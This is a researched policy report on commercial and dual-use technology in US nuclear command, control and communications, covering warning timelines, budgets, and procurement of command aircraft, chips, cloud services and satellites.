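# Commercial AI and dual-use technology in US nuclear command, control and communications

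## What NC3 does, and what counts as commercial or dual-use

Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, is the network of people, sensors, command posts, aircraft, satellites, radio links and software that connects the US president to the country's nuclear weapons. It carries warning of an attack to the president, and orders to the missile silos, submarines and bombers. The military built most of the present network piece by piece during the Cold War and is now replacing much of it. Private companies have always supplied parts of it, but more of the technology now has civilian customers too, and companies operate some of it themselves under government contract. Commercial artificial intelligence (AI) is also entering the systems around NC3.

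These changes matter mainly because they might affect what strategists call crisis stability, in which neither side gains, or believes it gains, by striking first. A government that fears losing its warning satellites, or its link to its own missiles, may conclude that waiting is more dangerous than striking first, even if the fear is mistaken.

### Functions and authority

Two terms often run together in this field. As Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, explains, nuclear command and control is the president's exercise of authority over nuclear operations, while NC3 is the means of exercising it: facilities, equipment, communications, procedures and people. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration's statement of nuclear policy, gave NC3 five functions, which Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, a study for the Federation of American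 Scientists, lists as follows:

- detecting an attack, warning of it and characterizing it;
- adaptive nuclear planning, which means adjusting strike options as events unfold;
- conferencing, so that the president can decide with advisers on the line;
- receiving and executing the president's orders;
- managing and directing the nuclear forces.

The Pentagon also uses an older list of five functions: situation monitoring, planning, decision-making, force direction and force management. The two lists overlap heavily, but "situation monitoring" is much broader than "warning". The U.S. Air Force instruction *Air Force Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3)* (2019) includes under that heading information on friendly forces, possible targets, emerging nuclear powers, and political and environmental events. On that reading, an intelligence feed can serve an NC3 function even if it isn't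 labeled as nuclear.

Only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons. *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's public handbook on nuclear matters, requires the president's "explicit authorization". The secretary of defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the senior commanders advise the president, who may also consult allies if the situation allows.

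The network around that person has to meet what officials call the always/never requirement: nuclear weapons must always work when the president orders their use and never work otherwise. Specialists call these positive and negative control. The two conflict, since any lock or check that stops an unauthorized launch could also stop an authorized one. To prevent unauthorized use, most US weapons carry permissive action links, electronic locks that open only with the right code. Two people must also act together at critical steps, and no one person knows enough to complete them alone.

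The "always" side depends on duplicate communication paths and on testing. Peter Hayes of the Nautilus Institute (a different author from Hays) obtained a 2020 instruction from US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which is responsible for nuclear forces. In *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (2026), Hayes reports that the armed services must estimate the probability that crews will receive a valid order and complete every step within the time limit. STRATCOM also grades the radio links between airborne command posts and missile launch facilities, rating them green at 99 percent connectivity and red below 96 percent. But it leaves out the estimate for crews and messages when it calculates weapon reliability. Hayes argues that the overall probability that a presidential order would produce the intended result is therefore unknown.

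### Why the counts differ

Published counts of NC3's component systems vary and are less certain than they look. In May 2025, the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025), a short briefing for members of Congress, put the number at 204. By August the Service had changed it to 250, and it kept that figure in the January 2026 edition. It attributes the number to what "some estimate", and the *Defense Primer* (2026) describes only some of the systems, so readers cannot tell which 46 the revision added or whether the military had fielded anything new.

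Other organizations' figures do not provide much of a check. The Institute for Security and Technology's *NC3 Primer on Strategic Warning Decision Support and Adaptive Targeting Subsystems* (2025) gives "more than 200", and an interview about it, *Separating the hype from reality* (2025), gives "approximately 204". *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026), by two of the institute's staff, gives over 250 components, citing the Congressional Research Service.

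The trouble most likely comes from deciding what counts as one system. The U.S. Air Force groups all the NC3 radios, terminals, messaging and conferencing equipment aboard one aircraft, or inside one command post, into a single "configuration element". Counting the radios separately would give a much larger total. The Air Force treats communications satellites and outside network links as "external dependencies", which it considers only for integration, testing and certification. It excludes early-warning radars and planning systems from its NC3 weapon system.

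Statements about the Air Force's share have the same problem. Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, says the service has over 100 separate NC3 systems. An officer quoted by Air Force Global Strike Command put its share at about 70 percent of the national total. Malone, in *AFNWC's NC3 Integration Directorate celebrates 10-year anniversary*, describes a core of 29 acquisition and sustainment programs. All three can be right, because a program may buy several systems and a system may contain many devices. Malone also recalls that a 2015 review found the systems "fractured and ill-defined", and that the Air Force has since drawn boundaries around them. Redrawing those boundaries can change a count without any change in the hardware.

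For commercial technology, where NC3's boundary is drawn matters more than how many systems it contains. A company-operated link may be essential to a nuclear command post but count only as an external dependency in the Air Force's scheme.

### From a launch to an order

An intercontinental ballistic missile launched at the United States from a foreign country would arrive in under 30 minutes. Infrared satellites would detect the launch first. The satellites of the Space-Based Infrared System, most of them in high orbits that keep pace with the Earth's rotation, pick up the heat of the burning motor within minutes of liftoff, according to Cortino and Murphy. Hays puts the warning time for an intercontinental attack at 15 to 30 minutes. Missiles launched from submarines or nearby territory may leave only a few minutes.

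Ground-based radars pick up the missile next, in the middle part of its flight. The main sites are in Alaska, California, Massachusetts, Greenland and the United Kingdom. The radars let the military confirm an attack with two kinds of sensor that work on different physical principles, which specialists call dual phenomenology. Satellites detect heat and radars detect radio waves reflected off an object, so sunlight or an aurora that caused a false reading in one would be unlikely to cause the same error in the other. A 1980 U.S. Senate print already describes the same two steps, satellite and then radar. Hays connects the Pentagon's written guidance on dual phenomenology to false alarms in 1979 and 1980.

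Dual phenomenology protects best against an error in one kind of sensor, and less against an error in the computers or communication lines that handle data from both kinds. Engineers call the latter a common-cause failure, in which one fault disables or misleads several supposedly independent systems at once.

The sensor reports go to the Integrated Tactical Warning/Attack Assessment system, a set of certified sensors, processing centers and communication links. The Department of Defense divides the system's work into surveillance, correlation, warning and assessment. Hayes's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (2026) describes some of the mechanics, based on a redacted STRATCOM instruction from 2011. Each report travels over both a fast link that would probably not survive an attack and a slower one that should, and software at the receiving center discards the redundant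 copy. Staff at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US-Canadian command, match the reports with other information, and operators confirm them by voice with the sensor sites. NORAD's commander then judges whether the warning is valid. This judgment is necessary because the potential for anomalous reports "can never be eliminated", as STRATCOM concedes in the instruction.

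If the warning stands, an emergency conference brings in the president, the secretary of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs over secure voice and data networks. The National Military Command Center in the Pentagon is the main hub. Hays describes a series of these conferences: participants weigh the warning data in the early ones, coordinate the response in a missile attack conference, and oversee sending the orders in a final one. The president can take part from the White House, Air Force One or an E-4B, a flying command post. A military aide carries the war plans and communications equipment in a briefcase, and the president proves his identity with codes from a card. He can choose a prepared option, ask for an adapted one, or wait. The United States deliberately leaves unclear whether it would launch on warning, after the first detonations, or only after the attack ended.

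A launch order goes out as an emergency action message, a short encrypted code. The Pentagon command center and STRATCOM prepare it and send it simultaneously by ultra-high-frequency radio, hardened military satellites, and E-6B aircraft, which trail long wire antennas to reach submerged submarines at very low frequencies. Crews decode the message, check that it is authentic, and carry out the remaining steps in pairs. According to a 1975 RAND report cited by the National Security Archive (2019), Minuteman missiles, the type still in American silos, would reach high altitude "about seven minutes" after the president's decision.

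Subtracting those seven minutes from Hays's 15 to 30 minutes of warning leaves roughly 8 to 23 minutes for everything before them: radar confirmation, NORAD's assessment, the conference and the decision. This estimate is rough because it combines a fifty-year-old figure for one missile with a present-day range, and it applies only if the president wants to launch before the incoming warheads land. It still shows why planners value any technology that speeds up the early steps, and why an error in those steps would be hard to catch.

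### Two meanings of "dual-use"

In writing on NC3, "dual-use" has two senses. In the civil-military sense, a dual-use technology is one that both civilians and the armed forces use. Drivers and airlines, for example, navigate by Global Positioning System satellites, which also carry most of the sensors the United States uses to detect nuclear explosions.

In its other sense, "dual-use" describes a military system that serves both nuclear and conventional missions. Analysts call this entanglement, and a plainer name is nuclear-conventional sharing. The standard example is the Advanced Extremely High Frequency constellation of hardened military communications satellites. These satellites can carry a presidential launch order, but Hays notes that their primary use has been conventional communication. An enemy who attacked them to win a conventional battle would also be attacking a nuclear link,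 and Washington might not be able to tell which the enemy intended.

Warning systems have a less familiar version of the same problem. Infrared satellites provide nuclear warning and also warn troops overseas of short-range missiles. Hayes reports that STRATCOM allows "little room for error" in strategic warning, but commanders in a regional war accept more false reports in exchange for speed, because the missiles aimed at them arrive so quickly. A change that suits one group, such as a faster algorithm that issues reports based on less evidence, could be wrong for the other.

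A component can be dual-use in one sense but not the other. The Extremely High Frequency satellites have no civilian customers but serve both nuclear and conventional missions. A commercial part installed in a nuclear-only system would be dual-use only in the civil-military sense. GPS is dual-use in both senses, since conventional bombs and civilian ships also navigate by it. Calling an NC3 component "dual-use" without specifying the sense therefore leaves unclear whether the risk is a supplier's weaknesses or an enemy's confusion about targets.

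### Products and services

"Commercial" needs a similar distinction. A commercial product is something the government buys on the open market and then owns. The E-4B, for example, is a modified Boeing 747, derived from aircraft the Air Force received in the 1970s. The Air Force shields it against the electromagnetic pulse of a nuclear explosion, equips it with military radios and decides when to modify it. The Air Force still depends on suppliers for parts and maintenance as the aircraft ages, but Boeing cannot alter it remotely or stop it from taking off.

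A commercial service is a capability that its supplier runs and can change. The Department of Defense lists both commercial and military satellites among the means NC3 uses to send and receive voice, video and data. When the government buys capacity on a commercial satellite, the operator still flies it, updates its software and decides who else may use it. The operator can also go bankrupt, suffer an intrusion or change its terms. The department says that some NC3 communications should work through nuclear effects, while others would drop out for minutes to hours, but it does not say which applies to the commercial links.

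Software can be a product or a service. An operating system on a government computer with no outside connection is close to a product, particularly if the government controls the updates. Cloud computing is a service. An AI model can be a fixed copy on the government's own machines or a hosted system that its developer revises every few weeks. The military can rely on a single test much more with the fixed copy, because the hosted system may change after the test.

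### Four grades of evidence

Outsiders cannot easily find out which commercial products and services NC3 uses. The U.S. Air Force refers readers to secret documents for the full definition of the NC3 system, and Hays notes that the directives on certifying its components are also secret. When STRATCOM released its testing instruction to the Nautilus Institute, it withheld even some unclassified passages, saying that together they would reveal classified relationships. The system is also hard to explain. In 2019 General John Hyten, then STRATCOM's commander, told Congress that it had never failed him in 27 months, and added, "I really can't effectively explain that to you." He attributed this to the system having been built fifty years earlier with many separate pathways.

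Claims about commercial dependence therefore vary widely in strength, and four grades help to keep them apart:

| Grade | What the evidence shows | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | A public document places the item inside NC3 | The Boeing 747 airframe of the E-4B |
| Feeding | A public document places it in a system that supplies NC3 | A commercial program in an intelligence network whose reports go to a nuclear command post |
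| Planned | Officials have announced it, but the military has not fielded it | A commercial satellite link in the budget for a future command aircraft |
| Inferred | Analysts deduce it from indirect evidence | A contract that names STRATCOM as the customer but not the system |

Only the E-4B entry is a real case; the others are illustrative examples. The grades measure how well the public record supports a claim, not how much the dependence would matter in a crisis. An inferred reliance on one cloud provider could be far more serious than a confirmed reliance on an airframe.

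The "feeding" grade matters most because so much lies just outside the formal boundary. Shanahan calls the number of non-NC3 networks, sensors and platforms that feed into the nuclear enterprise, or could connect with it, "staggering". The grade also helps explain an apparent contradiction between two accounts of AI in NC3. Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence of any nuclear-armed state intending to put AI directly into its NC3 systems. Two months earlier, Sylvia Mishra of the Institute for Security and Technology had said that AI had "long been integrated into NC3". But most of what Mishra described, such as software that helps sensors identify and track threats, belongs to capabilities that feed NC3, and Shanahan considers it almost certain that AI will spread into such neighboring systems. The two disagree more about where NC3 ends than about the technology. Mishra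 named no particular system, however, so her account alone doesn't establish that any specific commercial model is in use there.

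## Why the Pentagon buys commercial technology for NC3: history, budgets and testimony

Officials explain at length why NC3 needs replacing, but say much less about why the replacement should include commercial technology. The Congressional Research Service, discussing NC3's vulnerability to attack, notes that the Department of Defense "has also sought to leverage commercial systems" for future improvements, but does not elaborate. Of the reasons for buying commercial technology, survival under attack has the best official support. Testimony and budget documents often cite age and cost, but mostly as reasons to modernize. That these are also reasons to choose a commercial supplier is usually an inference.

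### Cold War precedents

Companies have supplied technology for nuclear command since the 1950s, on varying terms. The Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, or SAGE, was an air-defense network for tracking Soviet bombers, which Hays dates to the early 1950s. IBM built its computers to a design it had developed with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Lincoln Laboratory. No comparable computers were on sale, so the Air Force paid to develop them. IBM later applied what it had learned from this military work to civilian projects, including the SABRE airline reservation system.

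AUTOVON was the military's long-distance telephone network from the 1960s. The Pentagon leased the American part of it, mostly from AT&T, and the telephone companies owned and maintained the exchanges, some of which were in hardened underground buildings. Senior commanders could cut off lower-priority calls to get a line.

In the early 1970s, the Defense Department bought commercial mainframes for the Worldwide Military Command and Control System, which linked the Pentagon with its major commands. It chose Honeywell's 6000 series, which businesses and universities also used, to replace a mixture of incompatible machines. The military ran the mainframes in its own command centers with its own staff.

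Nuclear command has used a company-run service before, in AUTOVON. But AT&T was a regulated monopoly running a separate network for the armed forces, and changing an exchange usually meant sending technicians to it. Today, a cloud company or satellite operator often serves the military and many other customers from shared equipment, and can change the software for all of them remotely.

Frequent updating isn't new either. *The US nuclear forces' Dr. Strangelove-era messaging system* (Insinna, October 2019) describes young Air Force programmers at Offutt Air Force Base in Nebraska constantly rewriting the software for the Strategic Automated Command and Control System (SACCS), a network that carries launch orders to missile crews. The government decides what changes in SACCS and when. What is new with a modern commercial service is that the supplier makes those decisions, within whatever limits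 the contract sets.

### Old equipment and vanished suppliers

General Hyten of STRATCOM told Congress that the NC3 architecture was "robust, resilient, and ancient" and very hard to replace. Parts of it date from the 1960s, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nuclear C3 Upgrade Tops Modernization Priority List*.

SACCS is the best-known example. It stored data on 8-inch floppy disks until June 2019, when the Air Force moved it to solid-state storage. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, had drawn attention to the disks in *Information Technology* (2016), a review of aging government computers. GAO found that the system ran on a 1970s IBM computer and that spare parts were hard to find "because they are now obsolete", as quoted in an Associated Press story carried by Talking Points Memo. The Pentagon had planned to update the storage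 by the end of fiscal year 2017, but the change came almost two years late. Officers would say to Insinna only that they had also improved "speed or connectivity".

SACCS ran on an ordinary commercial minicomputer, the IBM Series/1, although people often treat the system as a relic of military technology. The Air Force kept using the computer long after IBM had moved on to other products, so a purchase that met the original need later left the service with obsolete parts.

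The E-4B command aircraft has a similar history. General Stephen Davis, head of Air Force Global Strike Command, told senators in April 2026 that the four-aircraft fleet was short of available planes because of its age, lengthening overhauls, obsolete parts and "diminishing manufacturing sources". *FY27 Posture for Department of War Nuclear Forces* (Davis, 2026) reports that the command has resorted to recovering unused components from a retired NASA 747. That was possible only because Boeing had sold the same airliner to other customers. A commercial design therefore helps as a fleet ages, because retired airliners can supply parts, but it does not keep a production line open.

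Davis links obsolescence to commercial buying for the B-52 bomber. Its engines will be unsustainable after 2030, and the Air Force is replacing them through its Commercial Engine Replacement Program. A modified off-the-shelf radar will replace a 1960s set that is running out of parts. For NC3, Davis lists upgrades such as a new very-low-frequency receiver and new mission-planning software, but doesn't propose a commercial product for any of them. Obsolescence may also be a reason to buy commercial technology for NC3, but the testimony doesn't establish that.

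### The cost of replacement

In its latest estimate, the Congressional Budget Office (2025) projects that NC3 and early warning will cost $154 billion from 2025 to 2034. The office estimates the cost of nuclear forces for Congress every two years, and four of its estimates show the trend. Arms Control Today (2021) reported the third.

| Estimate published | Years covered | NC3 and early warning |
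|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 2017–2026 | $58 billion |
| 2019 | 2019–2028 | $77 billion |
| 2021 | 2021–2030 | $94 billion |
| 2025 | 2025–2034 | $154 billion |

The increase is real, but the estimates overstate it because the office does not adjust for inflation and each new estimate drops two cheaper early years and adds two later ones. The plans have also grown. The 2025 report attributes part of the rise to the Space Force's decision to buy many more satellites for missile warning and tracking. Early warning now accounts for $78 billion, about half the total, with $41 billion for communications and $35 billion for command and control.

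Of the $154 billion, $79 billion would pay for modernization and $75 billion for operating and maintaining existing systems. Operations and maintenance would therefore take about half the money, a smaller share than GAO found in federal computing generally, where they took about 75 percent of the 2015 budget. But the NC3 total excludes cost overruns. The Congressional Budget Office expects overruns of $129 billion across all nuclear forces if costs grow as they have in the past, and does not estimate NC3's share.

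Saving money is a plausible motive for buying commercially, because a company that sells the same chip or cloud service to banks and airlines spreads the development cost over all of them. The saving shrinks once the military adds hardening, encryption and nuclear certification, the formal approval that equipment needs for use with nuclear weapons. Any saving is also difficult to see because the budget office counts only costs that it can tie directly to the nuclear mission. A commercial network that feeds NC3 but belongs to a conventional program would probably not appear in the total.

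### Where the research happens

When IBM built the SAGE computers, the federal government was the main customer for advanced computing and paid for much of the research. It funded about two-thirds of all US research and development in the mid-1960s, according to National Science Foundation statistics. Businesses overtook it around 1980 and now fund roughly three-quarters. These figures cover every field, including medicines and cars, so they only roughly indicate the shift in computing. Still, few would dispute that private companies now lead in processors, cloud computing and large AI models, so a military that wants the newest of these has to buy or adapt what those companies make.

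The Air Force planned to spend about $68 million on research into "leveraging emerging commercial-based technologies" for NC3, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported in July 2024 in *Can JADC2 Help the Air Force Build a New Nuclear Command and Control System?* Even if the Air Force spent it all in a single year, that would be about half a percent of the $14.1 billion that the Congressional Budget Office projected for NC3 and early warning in 2025. But the $68 million is a poor measure of NC3's total dependence on commercial technology, because the Pentagon also buys commercial parts in aircraft, terminals and software under other budget headings.

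### Joining nuclear and conventional networks

Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, or CJADC2, is the Pentagon's effort to connect sensors and weapons across the armed services and with allies, so that data from any sensor can quickly reach whoever needs it. It began as a conventional project, but Pentagon budget documents say that CJADC2 and NC3 "must be developed in synchronization".

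Lieutenant General Andrew Gebara, the Air Force's deputy chief of staff for nuclear matters, explained the reasoning in a 2024 interview that Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. He said that when he was a lieutenant, NC3 was "completely separate" from conventional command systems. The military could put a multibillion-dollar satellite into high orbit without worrying about it, because no enemy could reach it. Now enemies can, and Gebara wants NC3 to borrow from the conventional effort so that messages have another route if one fails.

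The old separation between nuclear and conventional systems was less complete than this account suggests. GAO's *Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*, a 2015 summary of a classified briefing, said that some NC3 components support everyday nuclear and conventional operations before a nuclear event, while others are meant to keep working through any threat. CJADC2 would extend the sharing that already existed in the everyday components.

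It would also open a mostly indirect path for commercial technology. A network that accepts data from many kinds of equipment can accept it from commercial equipment too, and any commercial cloud or satellite link that the conventional side adopts could end up carrying nuclear-related traffic. The magazine writes that nuclear leaders might use commercial as well as military components to stay connected under attack, but it does not attribute this directly to Gebara. Hays argues more explicitly that NC3 modernization must align with CJADC2 and with a "hybrid" space architecture, which combines government and commercial satellites, without making nuclear safety secondary to other goals.

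The fit is imperfect. In a 2024 report for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, Hays and Sarah Mineiro argued that conventional networks can favor speed and experimentation, while NC3 requires more caution because of the always/never requirement. Gebara also expects "a lot less automation" in nuclear command than in the conventional system.

### Many links instead of a few

An enemy who can disable four or five large satellites may be unable to disable several hundred small ones, and a message is harder to stop if it has several independent routes. Frank Calvelli, then the Air Force's head of space acquisition, applied this reasoning to missile warning in May 2024, when he called the next generation of large infrared satellites a "bridge" to a "proliferated and resilient" system in lower orbits, according to the Congressional Research Service. For fiscal year 2026, the Pentagon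 requested $3.5 billion for space-based warning and tracking and counted on another $9.4 billion from a separate budget law.

Those are government satellites, however, and the Pentagon can buy hundreds of satellites of its own, so the argument for many links does not by itself favor commercial ones. The advantage of commercial links is speed, because some companies already operate large constellations that the military can use without waiting to build its own. Commercial links also add variety, since an attack designed for one type of satellite may not work on another. In April 2024 the Space Force published a strategy for working with satellite companies. *Space Force lays out commercial partnerships plan to speed procurement* (Albon, 2024) described the strategy as broad in vision but "light on funding details".

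How well this belief would hold up in a nuclear war is disputed, because satellites without special hardening could fail within weeks or months of a nuclear explosion in space. Variety can also come from systems that don't rely on space. Davis told senators that Global Strike Command is developing a digital communications network that uses no satellites.

### Who decides what to buy

No single office buys NC3. Defense Secretary Jim Mattis made STRATCOM's commander the operational lead in 2018, after a review of how the Pentagon governed the system, but the armed services kept most of the purchasing. Most NC3 systems belong to the Department of the Air Force, which includes the Space Force, but the Navy buys the aircraft that relay orders to submarines.

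Funding is split the same way. Congress provided $593.8 million for STRATCOM's operations in fiscal year 2026, according to a Congressional Research Service profile of the command, while the services' budgets pay for the equipment they operate on its behalf. STRATCOM can state what it needs, but the services have to fund it from the same budgets that pay for fighters and ships.

Congress has tried several times to centralize NC3 oversight and budgeting. A law for fiscal year 2014 created a council to oversee communications for national leaders. Another, for 2024, set up what the Congressional Research Service calls a "unified major force program" for NC3, a budget category that combines spending from across the department, and required a yearly assessment of it. GAO's *Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2017) found that the Air Force had improved its oversight but had not yet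 focused on long-term needs. GAO's *Defense Nuclear Enterprise* (2018) called on the Pentagon to define roles and responsibilities more clearly, and a later GAO summary again recommended updating the guidance on who oversees NC3. In 2026 Hays still judged that too many responsibilities were split among organizations.

The Advanced Extremely High Frequency satellites, the hardened constellation that can carry a launch order, show the effect on buying. The first was launched in August 2010. In February 2024 STRATCOM's commander, General Anthony Cotton, told Congress that the constellation was complete but that the command-post terminals for using it were only "nearing fully-fielded status". The Pentagon had also put off developing terminals for bombers by several years, according to a GAO review that Air & Space Forces Magazine covered, and in April 2026 Davis was still describing new terminals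 for the B-52 as a work in progress. Technical trouble may explain part of the delay, but separate programs for satellites, terminals and aircraft make it easy for one to be ready before the others.

The Navy's E-6B now relays orders to submarines and serves as STRATCOM's airborne command post. Its planned successor, the E-130J, will only relay orders. The Air Force has therefore begun a separate program to replace the command post, and the Congressional Research Service reports that Congress restricted some Air Force funds until the service explained how it would buy the aircraft.

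This division could either encourage or hinder the adoption of commercial technology. A program office with a tight deadline and its own limited budget may welcome a ready-made service, and if several offices choose the same cloud company or chip, none of them may notice the shared dependence. But each additional authority that must approve a change makes it harder to adopt a service that its supplier updates constantly. Both effects are inferences from how the Pentagon buys, and they could occur at the same time in different programs.

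### The government-owned alternative

The Pentagon is still building its own systems. The Evolved Strategic SATCOM program, for which it requested $1.3 billion in fiscal year 2026, will replace the hardened satellites with new ones designed for nuclear use. Hays and Mineiro argued in their Atlantic Council report that any low-orbit satellite that supports NC3 should also be hardened against nuclear attack. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the Space Development Agency, which is building the military's large low-orbit network, has no public plans to do this.

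Isolation is the other main argument for government ownership. "You can't hack something that doesn't have an IP address," Lieutenant Colonel Jason Rossi, whose squadron maintained SACCS, told Insinna. Most remote attackers can't reach a network with no internet connection, but an insider or a tampered spare part could still compromise it. Hays adds that the risk rises where old equipment is connected to newer digital components. The argument also supports isolating a system more than it supports government ownership, since the isolated SACCS computer came from IBM.

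Maintaining such systems takes rare skills. Technicians on a modern network simply replace a broken circuit board, while civilian specialists on SACCS may spend hours at a microscope replacing a single copper wire. The Air Force hired civilians for this work because its own recruits would have needed years of training.

The Pentagon also relies on contractors for systems it owns. In June 2026 the Air Force awarded a joint venture of three small businesses a contract worth up to $984 million, or up to $246 million for each of the four aircraft in the fleet, to continue modernizing the E-4B's communications until 2037 (Bennet, 2026, *Joint Venture to Continue Modernization of USAF E-4B*). The Pentagon is paying for the E-4B's replacement at the same time, and requested $1.8 billion for it in fiscal year 2026.

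The most likely outcome is a mix of commercial and government-owned technology. The split might follow the two groups of components GAO described in 2015, with commercial services in the everyday part and government-owned equipment in the part that has to survive a nuclear attack. But most of a crisis would take place before any nuclear weapon exploded, when leaders would depend heavily on the everyday part for information and conversations.

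## Procurement records: aircraft, chips, cloud services and satellites

The Pentagon calls the part of NC3 that must survive a nuclear attack the "thin-line" (Hays and Mineiro 2024, *Modernizing Space-Based Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*). Procurement records show that it includes commercial products, chiefly the airliners that serve as flying command posts. Commercial services appear mostly at its edges, in rocket launches and pilot training, and in cloud computing whose military users the Pentagon does not fully disclose.

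### Aircraft

The E-4C Survivable Airborne Operations Center will replace the Air Force's four E-4B command posts. In April 2024 the Air Force awarded the contract to Sierra Nevada Corporation (SNC), a private company that had mostly modified smaller aircraft. Aviation Week's *Sierra Nevada Wins US Air Force Nightwatch Replacement Contract* (2024) puts the contract's value at $13 billion, including an initial award of $59 million. SNC was the only remaining competitor because Boeing, which designed the 747 airliner on which the E-4C is based, had dropped out in 2023 after failing to agree on contract terms, according to FlightGlobal.

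Sierra Nevada Corp. (SNC) bought five 747-8 airliners from Korean Air, according to Aviation Week's *How Sierra Nevada Corp. Is Starting To Build The Next Doomsday Fleet* (2024). SNC (2025) announced a first test flight on August 7, 2025, with more testing into 2026 to settle the design's technical baseline. Inside Defense's *SAOC begins flight testing* reported that four of the airliners were then at SNC's plant in Dayton, Ohio, awaiting modification. The E-4C was still on order in November 2026, when Trevithick (2026), in *Why The E-4B Nightwatch Always Shadows Air Force One*, counted four E-4Bs in service.

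Boeing delivered its last new 747 in January 2023, so the E-4C will enter service after 747 production has ended. Cargo airlines still fly the 747-8, which should keep parts available for some years, but the Air Force may eventually face the same parts shortages the E-4B has now. Secondhand airframes also come with wear. *Stringer cracks found in replacement E-4C Doomsday Planes* (2026), a post on the blog DC Newsroom, reported a $26.3 million contract change for structural repairs on one future E-4C. The post is weak evidence on its own, though a sister program has had similar problems.

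That program is the VC-25B, two 747-8s that Boeing is converting into the next Air Force One, from which a president could join a nuclear conference. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) reports that repairs of stress corrosion cracks continue and that the two aircraft are now scheduled for delivery in mid-2028 and mid-2029. It also reports that the contract excluded cybersecurity requirements. The program office plans to assess the flight-deck avionics in 2028 and 2029, and the government would pay for the engineering to fix any weakness. Using a commercial airframe can save years of design work, but the buyer still has to specify and pay for the security that a nuclear role requires.

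The Navy, by contrast, is moving away from airliners. Its present aircraft for relaying orders to submarines, a mission it calls TACAMO ("Take Charge and Move Out"), is the E-6B, a Boeing 707. The replacement, the E-130J, uses Lockheed Martin's C-130J-30, a military transport. Northrop Grumman describes it as an NC3 aircraft in *E-130J Phoenix II*. Northrop Grumman won the $3.5 billion contract in December 2024. According to Shephard Media, the contract covers three development aircraft, with options for up to three more. Lockheed Martin is also supplying training devices (Lockheed Martin, 2026). D'Urso (2026) reports in *U.S. Navy Receives First C-130J-30 for TACAMO Program* that the Navy accepted the first airframe for conversion in October 2026.

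The C-130's main advantage over the 707 is that it is still in production, whereas the 707 line closed in 1991. It can also use many more airfields, which makes it harder to destroy on the ground. But it flies lower and more slowly than a jet (Trevithick 2026, *Navy's New 'Doomsday Plane' Delayed*). It also carries less, so contractors are now cutting the weight of existing communications equipment. An independent assessment predicted the weight problem in September 2024, before the Navy signed the contract. The Navy has delayed the decision to begin production by about a year, to April 2029. It plans to field 31 aircraft, about twice the present fleet, according to Aviation Week's *New Report Details E-130J Tacamo Fleet Size, Costs*. Meanwhile, it is extending the life of the E-6B to fiscal year 2038.

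The E-130J's nuclear command role depends mostly on noncommercial equipment. Navy budget documents list encryption devices approved by the National Security Agency, hardening against electromagnetic pulse, and radios covering frequencies from very low frequency up to the band of the hardened satellites. The commercial part of the program is in training, where the Navy uses a contractor-owned Boeing 737 for some E-6B pilots. If the contractor withdrew the 737, training would suffer, but the operational aircraft could still relay an order.

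### Chips

Almost no public information identifies the chips in particular NC3 systems. Contractors do not publish parts lists for nuclear radios or missile guidance computers, so outsiders can only infer the suppliers from the Pentagon's general chip programs.

In the best known of these programs, the Defense Microelectronics Activity, a Pentagon agency, accredits "trusted" manufacturers whose facilities, staff and handling procedures protect a chip from tampering and its design from theft. The program began in 2004 with IBM as its main manufacturer, and GlobalFoundries took over when it bought IBM's chip plants in 2015. In September 2023 the Pentagon gave GlobalFoundries a ten-year contract with a ceiling of $3.1 billion and an initial award of $17.3 million. The company makes these chips in the United States in plants that also serve commercial customers.

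"Trusted" describes a chip's custody during manufacture, not whether its design is free of errors or whether it would survive radiation. Pentagon policy has applied the accreditation requirement mainly to chips designed or tailored for military use. An off-the-shelf processor or memory chip can enter a military system through a distributor, subject to other checks, without coming from an accredited production line. A command post could therefore contain both trusted custom chips and standard parts from factories in Asia.

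In orbit, charged particles degrade a chip's transistors over years, and a single particle can flip a stored bit. A nuclear explosion adds an intense pulse of gamma rays and X-rays, which drives unwanted currents through the whole chip and can erase its memory or burn it out. Designers can deal with much of the natural radiation by storing data in duplicate and correcting errors, even in chips made on a commercial production line. The nuclear pulse is harder to handle, so manufacturers often build the circuit in a thin layer of silicon on top of an insulator, which leaves less material in which the radiation can generate current. They then test the parts in specialized facilities.

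Few civilian customers will pay for radiation-hardened chips. The chips are usually made with older processes that have larger features, and in volumes too small to interest a company that makes millions of phone processors, so the Pentagon subsidizes the capacity. In 2019 it committed up to $170 million to SkyWater, a contract manufacturer in Minnesota, for work that included a radiation-hardened process. Honeywell also makes hardened chips in Minnesota, and the government's Sandia National Laboratories makes custom circuits for nuclear warheads. These plants probably supply NC3 and missile electronics, since so few others could, but no public contract links a chip from any of them to a named NC3 terminal.

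Assembly can delay a program even when the chips are available. The Space Force's planned missile-warning satellites in medium Earth orbit are eight months behind schedule, partly because of delays in assembling printed circuit boards, according to GAO.

### Cloud services and software

The Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability (JWCC) is the Pentagon's main contract for commercial cloud computing. In December 2022 the department awarded it to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, with a combined ceiling of $9 billion, replacing an earlier plan to rely on a single supplier. Military offices order from it at every classification level up to top secret, and officials have been planning a successor called JWCC Next. Having four suppliers helps the Pentagon bargain, but it does not by itself protect a particular program from an outage, because an application built for one company's cloud usually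 can't be moved quickly to another's.

The JWCC award did not mention NC3. STRATCOM and the Air Force can both buy through the contract, so some office concerned with nuclear forces very likely uses it for planning, logistics or email. This is an inference, and it does not extend to warning or launch orders.

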